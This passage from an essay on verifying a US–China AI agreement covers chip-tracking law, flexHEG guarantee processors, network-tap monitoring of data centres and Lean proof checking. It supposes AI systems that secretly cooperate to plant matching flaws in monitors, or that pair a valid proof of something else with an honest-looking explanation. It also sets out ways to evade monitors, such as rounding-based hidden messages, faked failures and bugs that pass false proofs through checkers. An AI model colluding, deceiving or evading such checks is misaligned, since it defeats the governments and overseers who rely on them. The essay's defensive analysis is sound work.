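The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster said they never put this in writing. This discrepancy would give a Chinese official good reason to trust Nvidia's public assurances less, although being able to add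 a tracking function is not evidence that the H20 has one.

As of early December 2026, the Act is not yet law but probably will be soon. The White House had discussed it with lawmakers without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

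This history is awkward for flexHEGs. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to be developed partly because of American export controls, and recommend that those controls require location checks and tamper protection. China would then be asked to accept a treaty device derived from equipment the United States developed to keep chips from reaching China.

### Whether an open design earns trust

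To address such suspicion, Petrie and colleagues propose making the device "fully open source and auditable". Chinese engineers could then read the design instead of relying on a company's denial. Experts from each side would go through it, justify every choice, and investigate anything without a good explanation. This is similar to the ban on black boxes in joint work on warhead detectors. States that still weren't satisfied could design a new device together from scratch.

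Publishing a design makes it much easier to trust, but is not always enough. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that America's National Security Agency (NSA) had weakened two encryption standards, both of which anyone could read. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, generated random numbers using two fixed values whose origin the standard did not properly explain. In 2007 cryptographers showed that whoever chose the values could have known a secret relationship between them and used it to predict the output. Readers of the standard could not tell whether anyone knew such a secret.

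The other standard, DES, is a cipher from the 1970s. Its designers, who had consulted the NSA, did not explain how they chose certain tables, and critics suspected a backdoor. Around 1990, academic researchers published a new method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. The designers had already known about the method and kept it secret. The critics could read every entry in the tables but still mistook a protection for a possible backdoor, because the designers knew more than they did. Reviewers of an AI's design would have the same problem, probably to a much greater degree.

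Physical parts are harder to review than code. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state taking part in joint design might propose an enclosure that a particular kind of laser could defeat, or components that interfere with each other electrically. They admit that such weaknesses "may be highly difficult to confidently protect against". In Thompson's evolved circuit, cells that seemed unconnected affected the output, which suggests that a wiring diagram might reveal little about such weaknesses.

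Rivals who could not agree on one guarantee processor could each build their own to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in the American processor would then be useless unless the Chinese one had a matching flaw, though either processor could still lock the device by producing a different output. The states would also need to trust the enclosure where the outputs are compared, so Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one side's enclosure inside the other's. If the two countries' AI systems secretly cooperated, as they do in *AI 2027*, they could put matching flaws in both processors.

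### Doubts about mutual confidence

Five months before the flexHEG reports, Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that rivals would probably find it hard to agree that existing advanced chips were trustworthy, since any of the many companies in the supply chain might have introduced a weakness. A new high-performance processor that both sides trusted would also have little precedent, and the open-source processors that came closest were far slower than AI chips.

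Scher and Thiergart still considered flexHEGs especially promising. They estimated that the technology would take two to five years and noted that a separate processor could be slower than the AI chip. They also thought governments could often make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access.

The flexHEG reports do not address these doubts directly, but the design avoids part of the problem because states would need to trust only the guarantee processor instead of the whole AI chip. That processor might still be fairly complex. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell chip. If it had a proportional share of the chip's transistors, it would have about a billion, roughly 250,000 times as many as the processor in Kütt and Glaser's warhead detector.

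Petrie and Aarne also argue that the device does not have to be perfectly secure, as long as cheating is not worthwhile. This is a good answer for a state that would have to break into thousands of enclosures and risk discovery, but it is much less convincing for the designer, who could put a hidden function in every unit with almost no extra effort.

Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about highly capable AI. They think it is "likely futile" to design mechanisms now that would withstand a superintelligent system, because hardware is slow to replace and such a system might find attacks that nobody had anticipated. Petrie and colleagues suggest having AI systems develop methods for checking what chips are doing, and using at least as much computing power to have other AIs review the results. This could catch many honest mistakes, but it would add little protection if the reviewing AIs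 missed the same flaws or had reasons to conceal them.

### What a human team could still judge

If human engineers designed a flexHEG, other engineers could probably carry out most of the three checks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, so governments could easily afford a review of the same size. For the conformity check, Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in a thousand and imaging some of those. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. It would probably miss small-scale cheating, though, and imaging also has limits.

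If a much more capable AI designed the device, the value of the published documents would vary a great deal.

| Published document | If human engineers wrote it | If a far more capable AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty rules and method of counting calculations | People can compare them with the agreement and look for loopholes | People can do the same, but may miss loopholes the AI has foreseen |
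| List of keyholders and code for counting signatures | People can check all of it | People can check nearly all of it, because it is short and has a known purpose |
| Circuit design of the guarantee processor | People can review it over months or years | People can judge it only if they wrote the specification and have a proof that the circuit meets it |
| Enclosure drawings and test results | People can judge resistance to known attacks | People can judge resistance to known attacks, but not whether the AI left an opening for an unknown one |
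| Software that recognises forbidden work | People can check fixed rules | People can check short, simple rules, but not a long program full of unfamiliar reasoning |

The software in the last row could become impossible to audit even if no AI designed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running beside the AI chip might one day look for disguised violations. Governments could publish all of that model's weights and still not know which violations it would miss, just as they could not tell what goals Consensus-1 had.

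Governments that wanted an AI's help could therefore write the rules, the list of keyholders and the processor's specification themselves, and let the AI design only the circuits that implement them. They could also choose a verification agreement, so that the device needed no off switch, and limit the device to simple measurements such as counting calculations. This device would be less capable than the one the AI would propose, but human engineers would have a reasonable chance of explaining each part.

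States would still need an enclosure they could trust. Petrie and Aarne point out that it could be as large as an entire data centre, in which case guards, cameras and seals would provide much of the security. States might then be able to do without a jointly trusted chip by monitoring the building from outside the chips.

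## Data-centre monitoring without a jointly trusted chip

A data centre is of little use to its owner unless data can get in and results can get out. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore proposes leaving the AI chips alone and monitoring the cables that connect them to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the device that would sit on the cables. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft that Cankaya published partly so that experts would point out its mistakes, describes the rest of the system. Operators could add the equipment to existing data centres, and most of it is already sold for other purposes.

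### One request, followed through the system

Suppose American inspectors monitor a Chinese data centre. (Chinese inspectors would monitor American ones in the same way.) The Chinese operator divides its AI chips into groups of perhaps a few hundred, and each group can exchange data with the outside world only through a monitored fibre-optic link. A user sends a question to a model running in one of these groups, and the model replies.

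1. A splitter copies the light in the fibre. One copy travels on as usual, and the other goes to a small American-made device called a network tap.
2. The tap calculates a short fingerprint of each batch of data and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors. It does not know whether a batch contains a reply, a file or half of each.
3. A second splitter gives the Chinese operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator calculates the same fingerprints from its own data and confirms that nothing else is leaving.
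4. The operator stores the original data and keeps a log of what each batch was.
5. Days or months later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed facility inside the data centre.
6. The facility contains American computers, Chinese computers and a third party's computers. Each set checks the data against the fingerprints, runs the model again on the same question and compares the replies. It also checks whether the treaty allows that model and that use.
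7. If all the computers agree, the facility releases a very short answer, such as a list of the fingerprints that passed. If they disagree, it releases nothing and the two sides investigate.

The fingerprint is a cryptographic commitment, so the operator can't change the data later without detection. With SHA-256, a common method, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. To swap a forbidden workload for an innocent one, the operator would have to find innocent data with the same fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to do that, though an AI might discover one.

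An operator that cannot produce the matching data fails the check. A reply that differs from the logged one is harder to interpret, because the log may be false or the equipment may be faulty. Since the operator has to keep its records, inspectors can also recheck old ones with better software, so a cheater has to fool future tools as well as current ones.

### Why each side can rely on its own processors

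The inspectors need the tap to calculate fingerprints correctly, and they have reason to believe it does because their own country made it. The operator has no reason to trust an American chip that reads all its traffic, but doesn't have to look inside the chip, because the operator can see every bit that comes out and knows what each bit should be.

However, a rigged tap might send secrets through tiny changes in the timing or colour of its light pulses. The fingerprints therefore pass through a Chinese-made relay, which turns the light into an electrical signal and then into fresh light on its own schedule. This removes any hidden pattern but also gives the operator a chance to alter the fingerprints, so another splitter sends the American device a copy of the relay's output.

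The operator could also try to smuggle out the results of forbidden work in its ordinary network traffic, by hiding them in numbers that the sender can choose freely, such as the starting number of a connection. A filter overwrites these with random numbers, which have to be unpredictable because outsiders who could guess them might hijack the connection. Neither side can be allowed to choose the random numbers, so the two sides' devices generate them together. Each device picks a number and gives the other a fingerprint of it, and then both reveal their numbers. If the Chinese number is 1011 and the American number is 0110, the devices write a 1 wherever the digits differ and get 1101. The result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers was.

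Re-running a large AI model takes a powerful chip, and a government may not have one that it trusts. Cankaya gives the heavy calculation to an untrusted AI chip and leaves only the comparison to a small trusted processor. The processor sends the question to the AI chip but withholds the operator's claimed reply, so a rigged chip can't simply copy it. Withholding the reply would not help if the original chip and the second chip contained the same hidden function, because both would give the same wrong reply to the same question.

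### What inspectors examine and what they never trust

Cankaya divides the equipment and the site as follows.

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | People who enter or leave and the devices they touch; cables of the taps and sensors; the outer perimeter; suspicious radio signals or sound from the servers |
| Occasional inspection of random samples | Splitters, one-way links and other analogue parts that the system depends on; analogue sensors; seals; evidence of who made each device |
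| No trust, even after inspection | Any chip that the party relying on it did not make and assemble at home; any software that this party neither wrote nor can verify mathematically |

Both sides have to accept the analogue parts, but these are simple. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some light crosses from one to the other, and an inspector can check it with a microscope. It has no memory or logic that could contain a hidden function. A one-way link can have a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so the receiving end has no means of sending a signal back. If a proper inspection would destroy a part, the inspectors can replace it with a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

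Cankaya distrusts chips partly because attempts to build shared electronics for warhead inspection failed. His system requires two rivals to accept the same piece of glass, rather than the same processor, as FlexHEGs would. His system favours countries that can make their own chips, because a country without a chip factory would have to borrow an ally's processor and trust a device it did not make.

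### How much a random sample catches

Suppose the inspectors re-run 0.1 per cent of all workloads, chosen at random. A single forbidden workload then has a 99.9 per cent chance of not being selected. If the operator runs 5,000 forbidden workloads, the inspectors have about a 99.3 per cent chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.999^5,000). That chance falls to 63 per cent with 1,000 forbidden workloads and to under 10 per cent with 100.

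This kind of sampling works well for finding the training of a large model, because that takes far more than 5,000 steps, but poorly for finding one dangerous question put to a permitted model. Cankaya regards the secret use of permitted models for forbidden purposes as the hardest violation to detect.

Cankaya and colleagues present the arithmetic in a way that makes auditing look much less demanding. They calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who misreports 0.1 per cent of its records, however many records there are. But in one of their examples, a cluster of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so an operator who misreported 0.1 per cent would be hiding about 17 million. To have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of 5,000 forbidden requests made that day, inspectors would need to re-run about 17 million requests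 instead of 3,200. That might still be practical, because if each re-run took ten times as much computing power as the original, the audit would use about 1 per cent of the cluster's capacity.

All these figures depend on the software in the sealed facility identifying every forbidden workload it checks. If it identifies only half, the chance of catching an operator who runs 5,000 forbidden workloads falls from 99.3 to 92 per cent.

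Cankaya's fallback is to replace the sealed facility with zero-knowledge proofs, which would show that a particular model produced a given reply without revealing the model. These proofs are slow to produce. One published system needed 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A hundred chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests were false, but in the example cluster that would still allow nearly five million false requests a day.

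### Messages hidden in ordinary replies

Running a model twice on the same prompt does not always give the same reply, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the rounded result. An ordinary computer gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, but 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). AI chips add up many numbers, and the order can depend on things like how many requests they are handling at once. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs.

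If auditors accept such differences as harmless, the operator can choose some of them deliberately to encode a secret message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, which is a word or part of a word. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the whole cluster is busy and the operator controls every reply, but it is by far the largest leak left in the design.

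The leak can probably be closed. The operator would log the hardware, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch, and the auditors would repeat the additions in the same order. Only the batch size changes while a model is serving users, so the extra record is small. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that gives repeatable results with little loss of speed. If exact repetition becomes normal, auditors will no longer have to tolerate any differences.

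Other leaks are much smaller. An operator could fake a machine failure and use the point at which a reply broke off as a signal. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day in a cluster of this size, and each could hide about 13 bits. That is roughly 150 characters of text a day, too little for a stolen model but enough for a short order or a password.

Taps on the outside links also cannot detect work whose results stay in the building. An operator might train a forbidden model and keep it there until the inspectors had gone. To prevent this, inspectors could fill all the memory in a group of machines with random data, then ask for random pieces of it back. If the machines return every piece quickly, they have no room for anything else. *Memory Wipes*, by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm that works on AI verification, estimates that this would take about 24 hours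 for one of Nvidia's GB200 systems because its disks are slow, or about 43 minutes without the disks. Inspectors could reasonably ask operators to keep disks out of the monitored machines.

### When a hidden cheater is deterred

Cankaya does not try to make cheating impossible. He assumes that a state which breaks the treaty wants to keep this secret, since its rival would otherwise respond, and he borrows a condition from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Cheating does not pay if

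*P* × *C* > *G*,

where *P* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost of exposure and *G* is the expected gain from cheating.

If a state would lose twice as much from exposure as it hopes to gain from cheating, any detection chance above 50 per cent is enough to deter it. Sampling 0.1 per cent of workloads gives a 50 per cent chance of detection once the state has run about 700 forbidden ones. The treaty would not deter a state that needed fewer, so negotiators would have to ask how much harm a state could do with 700 workloads.

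A state that cheats in secret is at a disadvantage because it must avoid detection every time, whereas someone attacking a bank's computers can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. Extra layers of monitoring also help. Two independent methods that each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation have a 75 per cent chance together, though the second adds nothing if the same trick defeats both.

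However, *P* can never exceed 1, so monitoring cannot deter a state that expects to gain more from cheating than it would lose if caught. A government that believes the winner of the AI race will dominate the world may not fear any penalty its rival could impose. The condition also doesn't apply to a state willing to break the treaty openly. Such a state still owns the chips and can send the inspectors home, although its rival would find out immediately.

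### Guards, false alarms and rehearsals

The design relies on cameras, sensors and vetted guards from different backgrounds, because Cankaya doubts that engineers will soon, "if ever", find a way to make equipment reveal all tampering by a highly capable state. The design also has to stop the operator from sending data by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks filters and jammers could keep these hidden channels below a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

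The sealed facility needs stricter protection because it contains American computers working on Chinese secrets, and Cankaya notes that even a few leaked bits could matter. The facility might fill only three racks, so guards could watch it far more closely than a whole data centre. But he has not yet worked out how to install the rival computers securely, or even how to power them.

False alarms could be the hardest political problem. A failed check does not show whether somebody cheated, a program had a bug or a cosmic ray flipped a bit. If both sides dismiss failed checks as malfunctions, a cheater has a ready excuse, but if they treat each one as a violation, the treaty will soon collapse.

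If inspectors re-run 17 million requests a day and one honest re-run in a million fails, they will get about 17 false alarms every day. An operator who slips 5,000 forbidden workloads into one day's traffic should expect about five failed checks, which would be easy to overlook among the other 17. The 99 per cent figure therefore means little unless somebody investigates every failure. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical faults and to agree in advance on increasingly intrusive investigations, but he leaves the details open. The operator would usually know most about a fault and also have the strongest motive to call it an accident. If AI systems ran the data centre, its human staff might only be able to pass on the AI's explanation.

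A state that wanted to cheat could also practise. Most of the equipment is ordinary, so the state could build a replica of the monitoring system, attack it in secret and use only the methods that worked reliably. This removes much of the disadvantage of having to succeed every time, because the failed attempts happen on the replica. Cankaya replies that the attacker would still have to defeat every layer at once. The attacker would have to make a tap produce false fingerprints that held up in later audits, because inspectors would notice missing fingerprints if the tap were switched off.

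### If a superintelligence wrote the protocol or designed the processors

If an AI far more capable than people proposed this protocol and human engineers built the devices, people could still check much of it. They could repeat the sampling arithmetic by hand, choose the samples by rolling dice, and examine the splitters under a microscope. The method for calculating fingerprints is public, so they could also recalculate any fingerprint on a computer made decades before the AI existed.

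Reviewers could not confirm that the monitored link was the only way for data to leave the building. The whole system depends on this, and guards can block only the channels that people know about. A designer with a better grasp of physics might know of another. The AI might also have written the rules so that thousands of permitted workloads could add up to a forbidden one. Reviewers would have a better chance of noticing that, because the rules are short and in plain language.

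The protection would be much weaker if AI systems had also designed each side's "domestic" processors. Cankaya's rule assumes that a country understands and controls what it makes, but it might not if its factories were building an AI's design. The cross-checks would still expose a rigged tap if the other side's devices had not been rigged too. But Cankaya stresses that they depend on the devices not sharing weaknesses, and, as with paired flexHEG processors, secretly cooperating AIs could build in matching weaknesses. The American tap could issue a false fingerprint, the Chinese device could confirm it, and the computers in the sealed facility could later report no violations. The third party's computer would help only if neither AI had influenced its design.

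Governments could avoid this by having people design the small processors. Cankaya mentions TrustGuard, an academic prototype in which a simple gatekeeper checks an untrusted processor's work before releasing any output. Its description is 3,543 lines long, so an engineer reading 100 lines an hour would finish in about 35 hours. A tap that only calculates fingerprints and can't be reprogrammed might be about as simple. Human engineers could write it from scratch without AI help.

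The software that judges the workloads can't be that simple. It has to decide, for example, whether a long technical answer helped someone build a weapon, and Cankaya expects AI inspectors to do much of this work. Re-running a workload shows only that a permitted model produced a given reply, so it could not expose a hidden goal like Consensus-1's.

### A plan built on this kind of monitoring

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its recommended slowdown as another detailed scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 until 2040.

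Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side can audit the other. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems for roughly a decade of research on alignment and other problems.

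This order of events avoids much of the difficulty with AI-designed machinery, because people install the monitoring before any AI exists that they cannot understand. The difficulty returns at the end, around 2040, when the governments have become very certain that their AI systems are aligned and give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Network taps could show which AI was running, but not whether the governments were right to be so certain.

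By the plan's estimate, the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. Most sit in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. The plan depends on this tracking because taps can monitor only the data centres that inspectors know about, and Cankaya and colleagues do not try to solve the problem of undeclared chips.

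In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the start of 2029, so the missing 1.5 per cent would still equal three million of them, or 15 clusters of 200,000. Astral Codex Ten reports the scenario's estimate that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate assumes that better algorithms don't reach the secret project, which is one reason the plan restricts research on algorithms while allowing the number of chips to grow.

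The authors worry less about ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports their estimate that training one leading model on phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world. No government could organise that in secret, so inspectors would not need to monitor people's homes.

Alexander writes that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, while Harack and colleagues estimate about five. The existing trials are small. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot that combines network taps and re-running on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its test equipment and publish the results, including the failures. Cost is unlikely to be the main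 obstacle. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts even the more demanding taps, on cables inside the data centre, at 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the centre's total cost. One to two years seems plausible for a system that detects large training runs, but optimistic for one that has to withstand years of attacks by a rival state.

Many critics of the plan worry more about what happens outside the monitored buildings. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety claims. Counting chips and tapping cables would do little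 to stop governments from running such an algorithm. Another reader pointed out that if both governments learned of it, each could run it without the other knowing.

Other critics of the plan would limit the chips themselves. One commenter suggested letting research on algorithms continue but heavily restricting the supply of computing power, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. It would also leave inspectors with fewer data centres to watch. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that the plan builds up a huge stock of chips, which governments could quickly turn to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo discussed Davidson's feedback on a Lawfare podcast and explained why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

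The essay *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the proposal the strongest yet but argues that its main weakness is people's conduct rather than the technology. Officials might receive good evidence of a violation and explain it away. False alarms would make this easier, because an official who blamed a malfunction would usually be right.

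## Proofs and programs written by AI and checked by small tools

A government that received an AI-written monitoring program, or a million-line description of a chip, could ask the AI to prove that the program or description meets its specification. People would need a program to check the proof and good reasons to trust that program, but they would not have to follow the proof themselves. Mathematicians have already begun to work this way.

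On 4 December 2026, OpenAI published a proof, found by one of its internal models, that exotic four-dimensional spheres exist. These are spaces that can be stretched continuously, but not smoothly, into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. The work fills six papers of about 465 pages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*. Paul Wedrich, a mathematician at the University of Hamburg, said specialists had only begun to study the details, 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) reports. OpenAI had also proved the central claim in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so that claim could be checked before the specialists finished. Four days earlier, Anthropic had released AI-discovered results on cryptography and, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, had also put the main claims into Lean.

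Until recently, translating a long research proof into checkable form would have taken far too much work. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a rule of thumb that one page of an undergraduate textbook takes forty hours to translate. He guesses that a research page takes twenty times as long, which gives 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. That is about 66 years of full-time work for one person, and OpenAI did it in 17 hours.

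### What a proof checker's kernel does

Most of Lean helps the author by suggesting steps, filling in details and allowing readable notation. Mistakes in this part usually do little harm, because it has to write out the whole argument in tiny steps, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules.

One familiar rule of logic allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A short proof about a chip might use it twice:

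1. If the signature is invalid, the gate stays shut. (given)
2. If the gate stays shut, the program does not run. (given)
3. The signature is invalid. (given)
4. The gate stays shut. (from 3 and 1)
5. The program does not run. (from 4 and 2)

To check line 5, the kernel looks up lines 4 and 2 and confirms that line 2 has the form "if line 4, then line 5". If the author had cited line 1 by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof. The check doesn't depend on what "gate" means, or on whether a student or a superintelligence wrote the lines.

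Lean's real rules also cover definitions and functions, among other things, so its official kernel has several thousand lines of code. HOL Light, an older system, has a kernel of about 400 lines. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Someone reading 100 lines an hour would need 130,000 hours to read that proof, but only 50 hours for a kernel of 5,000 lines.

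Anyone can also write another kernel and run the same proof through it. In late November 2026 Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, in languages from Rust to COBOL. The site tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and an independent one called nanoda reject all 97 invalid proofs, while a checker written in Fortran accepts six. Rechecking Lean's main library of mathematics takes the official kernel about 34 minutes of processor time and the fastest checker about one minute. Two rival governments could therefore each check an AI's proof with a kernel that their own engineers had written.

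### A false proof that passed two checkers

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used AI help to produce a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he published but which was wrong. The conjecture says that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, another Lean proof checker, both accepted the disproof.

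In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura, traces this to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel skipped a check on one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but it failed to detect a wrong name in another kind of expression. The disproof put an expression that nanoda would wrongly accept in the part that the official kernel didn't check. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the official kernel's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

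Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the kernel bug was reported. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could defeat even the procedure they recommend for suspicious proofs. A few days earlier, they had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that this earlier bug did not affect the recommended procedure. Researchers have found such bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*.

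De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work, because the false proof needed a different bug in each. That is reassuring if a proof's author is honest or not very capable, but a superintelligent author could search every published checker for flaws that a single proof could exploit together. Some checkers also have a shared blind spot, a flaw they all miss for the same reason. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, and lean4lean did share the bug behind the Collatz disproof.

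Governments have two defences that take fairly little work. They can write a new checker after the AI has handed over its proof, so that the AI cannot have fitted the proof to that checker's flaws. They can also prove that a checker is correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) did this for parts of a Lean kernel and found a soundness bug in the process. That kind of proof must be checked too, but people could use an older and simpler checker for it.

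Trail of Bits, a security company, wrote a short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepted without any bug in its kernel. The proof exploited an operation that extracts part of a text. When the starting position was extremely large, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Together, these results implied that an empty text was not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. This worked only because the proof used an option that makes Lean trust compiled programs. A standard command that lists a proof's assumptions reveals the use of that option, so reviewers have to read that list as well.

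### What people still have to read

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes how to check proofs whose author may be malicious, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. People first write a "challenge" file that contains the definitions and the statement to prove. The author then submits a proof. A tool called comparator builds the proof in an isolated environment, confirms that its statement and definitions match the challenge exactly, checks that it uses only permitted assumptions, and runs it through several kernels. The manual recommends this procedure for high-risk cases, such as "unaligned AI".

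This would have seemed excessive not long ago. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, imagined a contractor who fakes the verification of an operating system, perhaps by tampering with how formulas appear on the screen. He thought that designing proof software to withstand such fraud "smacks of paranoia", and preferred proofs that sceptical people could read for themselves. Governments could apply his advice only to the challenge file, because nobody will read 13 million lines.

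They would have to read that file carefully, including every definition. For example, the file might state that "no training run exceeds 10²⁶ calculations". If it defines a calculation as an operation on 16-bit numbers, a developer who trains a model entirely in 8-bit numbers performs no calculations under that definition, and every kernel will correctly accept a proof that the device enforces the limit. This specification check requires people who know what the negotiators meant and how developers train AI systems.

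An explanation in ordinary language is no substitute for reading the formal statement. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof about exotic spheres also uses a different argument from the papers. IT之家 reports that it proves only that such a sphere exists, while the papers also claim, for example, that there are infinitely many. An AI that designs a chip could likewise supply a clear, honest-looking explanation of it along with a valid proof of something else.

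### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof about working system software concerns seL4. It is a kernel in another sense of the word, the core of an operating system, which controls memory and decides what each program may do. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research centre NICTA used Isabelle to prove that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code never do anything the specification rules out. As a result, no input can crash the kernel or make it overwrite memory by accident. The proof took some 20 person-years and runs to about 200,000 lines, for a specification of about 5,000. The work exposed 144 bugs in the code, after ordinary testing had found 16.

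The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that about 600 lines of assembly code and the start-up code worked, and that the hardware behaved as expected. Researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler. They also proved that seL4 can stop programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission, though this proof does not cover information that leaks through timing.

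One of the seL4 proof's hardware assumptions turned out to be false on many Intel processors. In 2018, researchers published Meltdown, an attack that let a program on those processors read memory it should not have been able to read. The proof contained no mistake, but the seL4 developers still had to add a workaround.

AI-written software has similar gaps. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes a test in which another AI agent attacked the program with more than 105 million inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that reads archive headers, which nobody had verified. The other was in the runtime, the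 supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. When a file's stated size was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own records and the sum wrapped round to 23, so the program tried to read the data into 23 bytes of memory.

The theorem about returning the original also doesn't guarantee that the program compresses anything, since a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it.

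In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe using AI to prove that cryptographic code already in commercial use is correct. They write that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's kernel checks every proof. The false Collatz proof, two months later, showed that this claim was a little too strong. Their method also relies on software that translates the original code into Lean, and a translation error could lead to a valid proof about a slightly different program.

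### A chip that runs only signed programs

The designer of an enforcement chip might start with the rule "the chip runs only signed programs". To prove it, the designer first shows that the rule holds when the chip is switched on, because nothing is running yet. The designer then shows that a program can start only through one gate, which opens only after the chip has checked a signature. So if the rule holds at one tick of the clock, it holds at the next, and therefore at every later tick. A kernel could check this proof in a moment.

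A chip can be proven to run only signed programs and still leak a secret key. Its designer could add a circuit that makes the chip draw 301 watts instead of 300 whenever the next bit of the key is a 1. Anyone with access to the electricity meter could then read the key. At one bit a second, a 256-bit key would leak in 4 minutes and 16 seconds. The proof would remain valid because it covers only which programs the chip runs.

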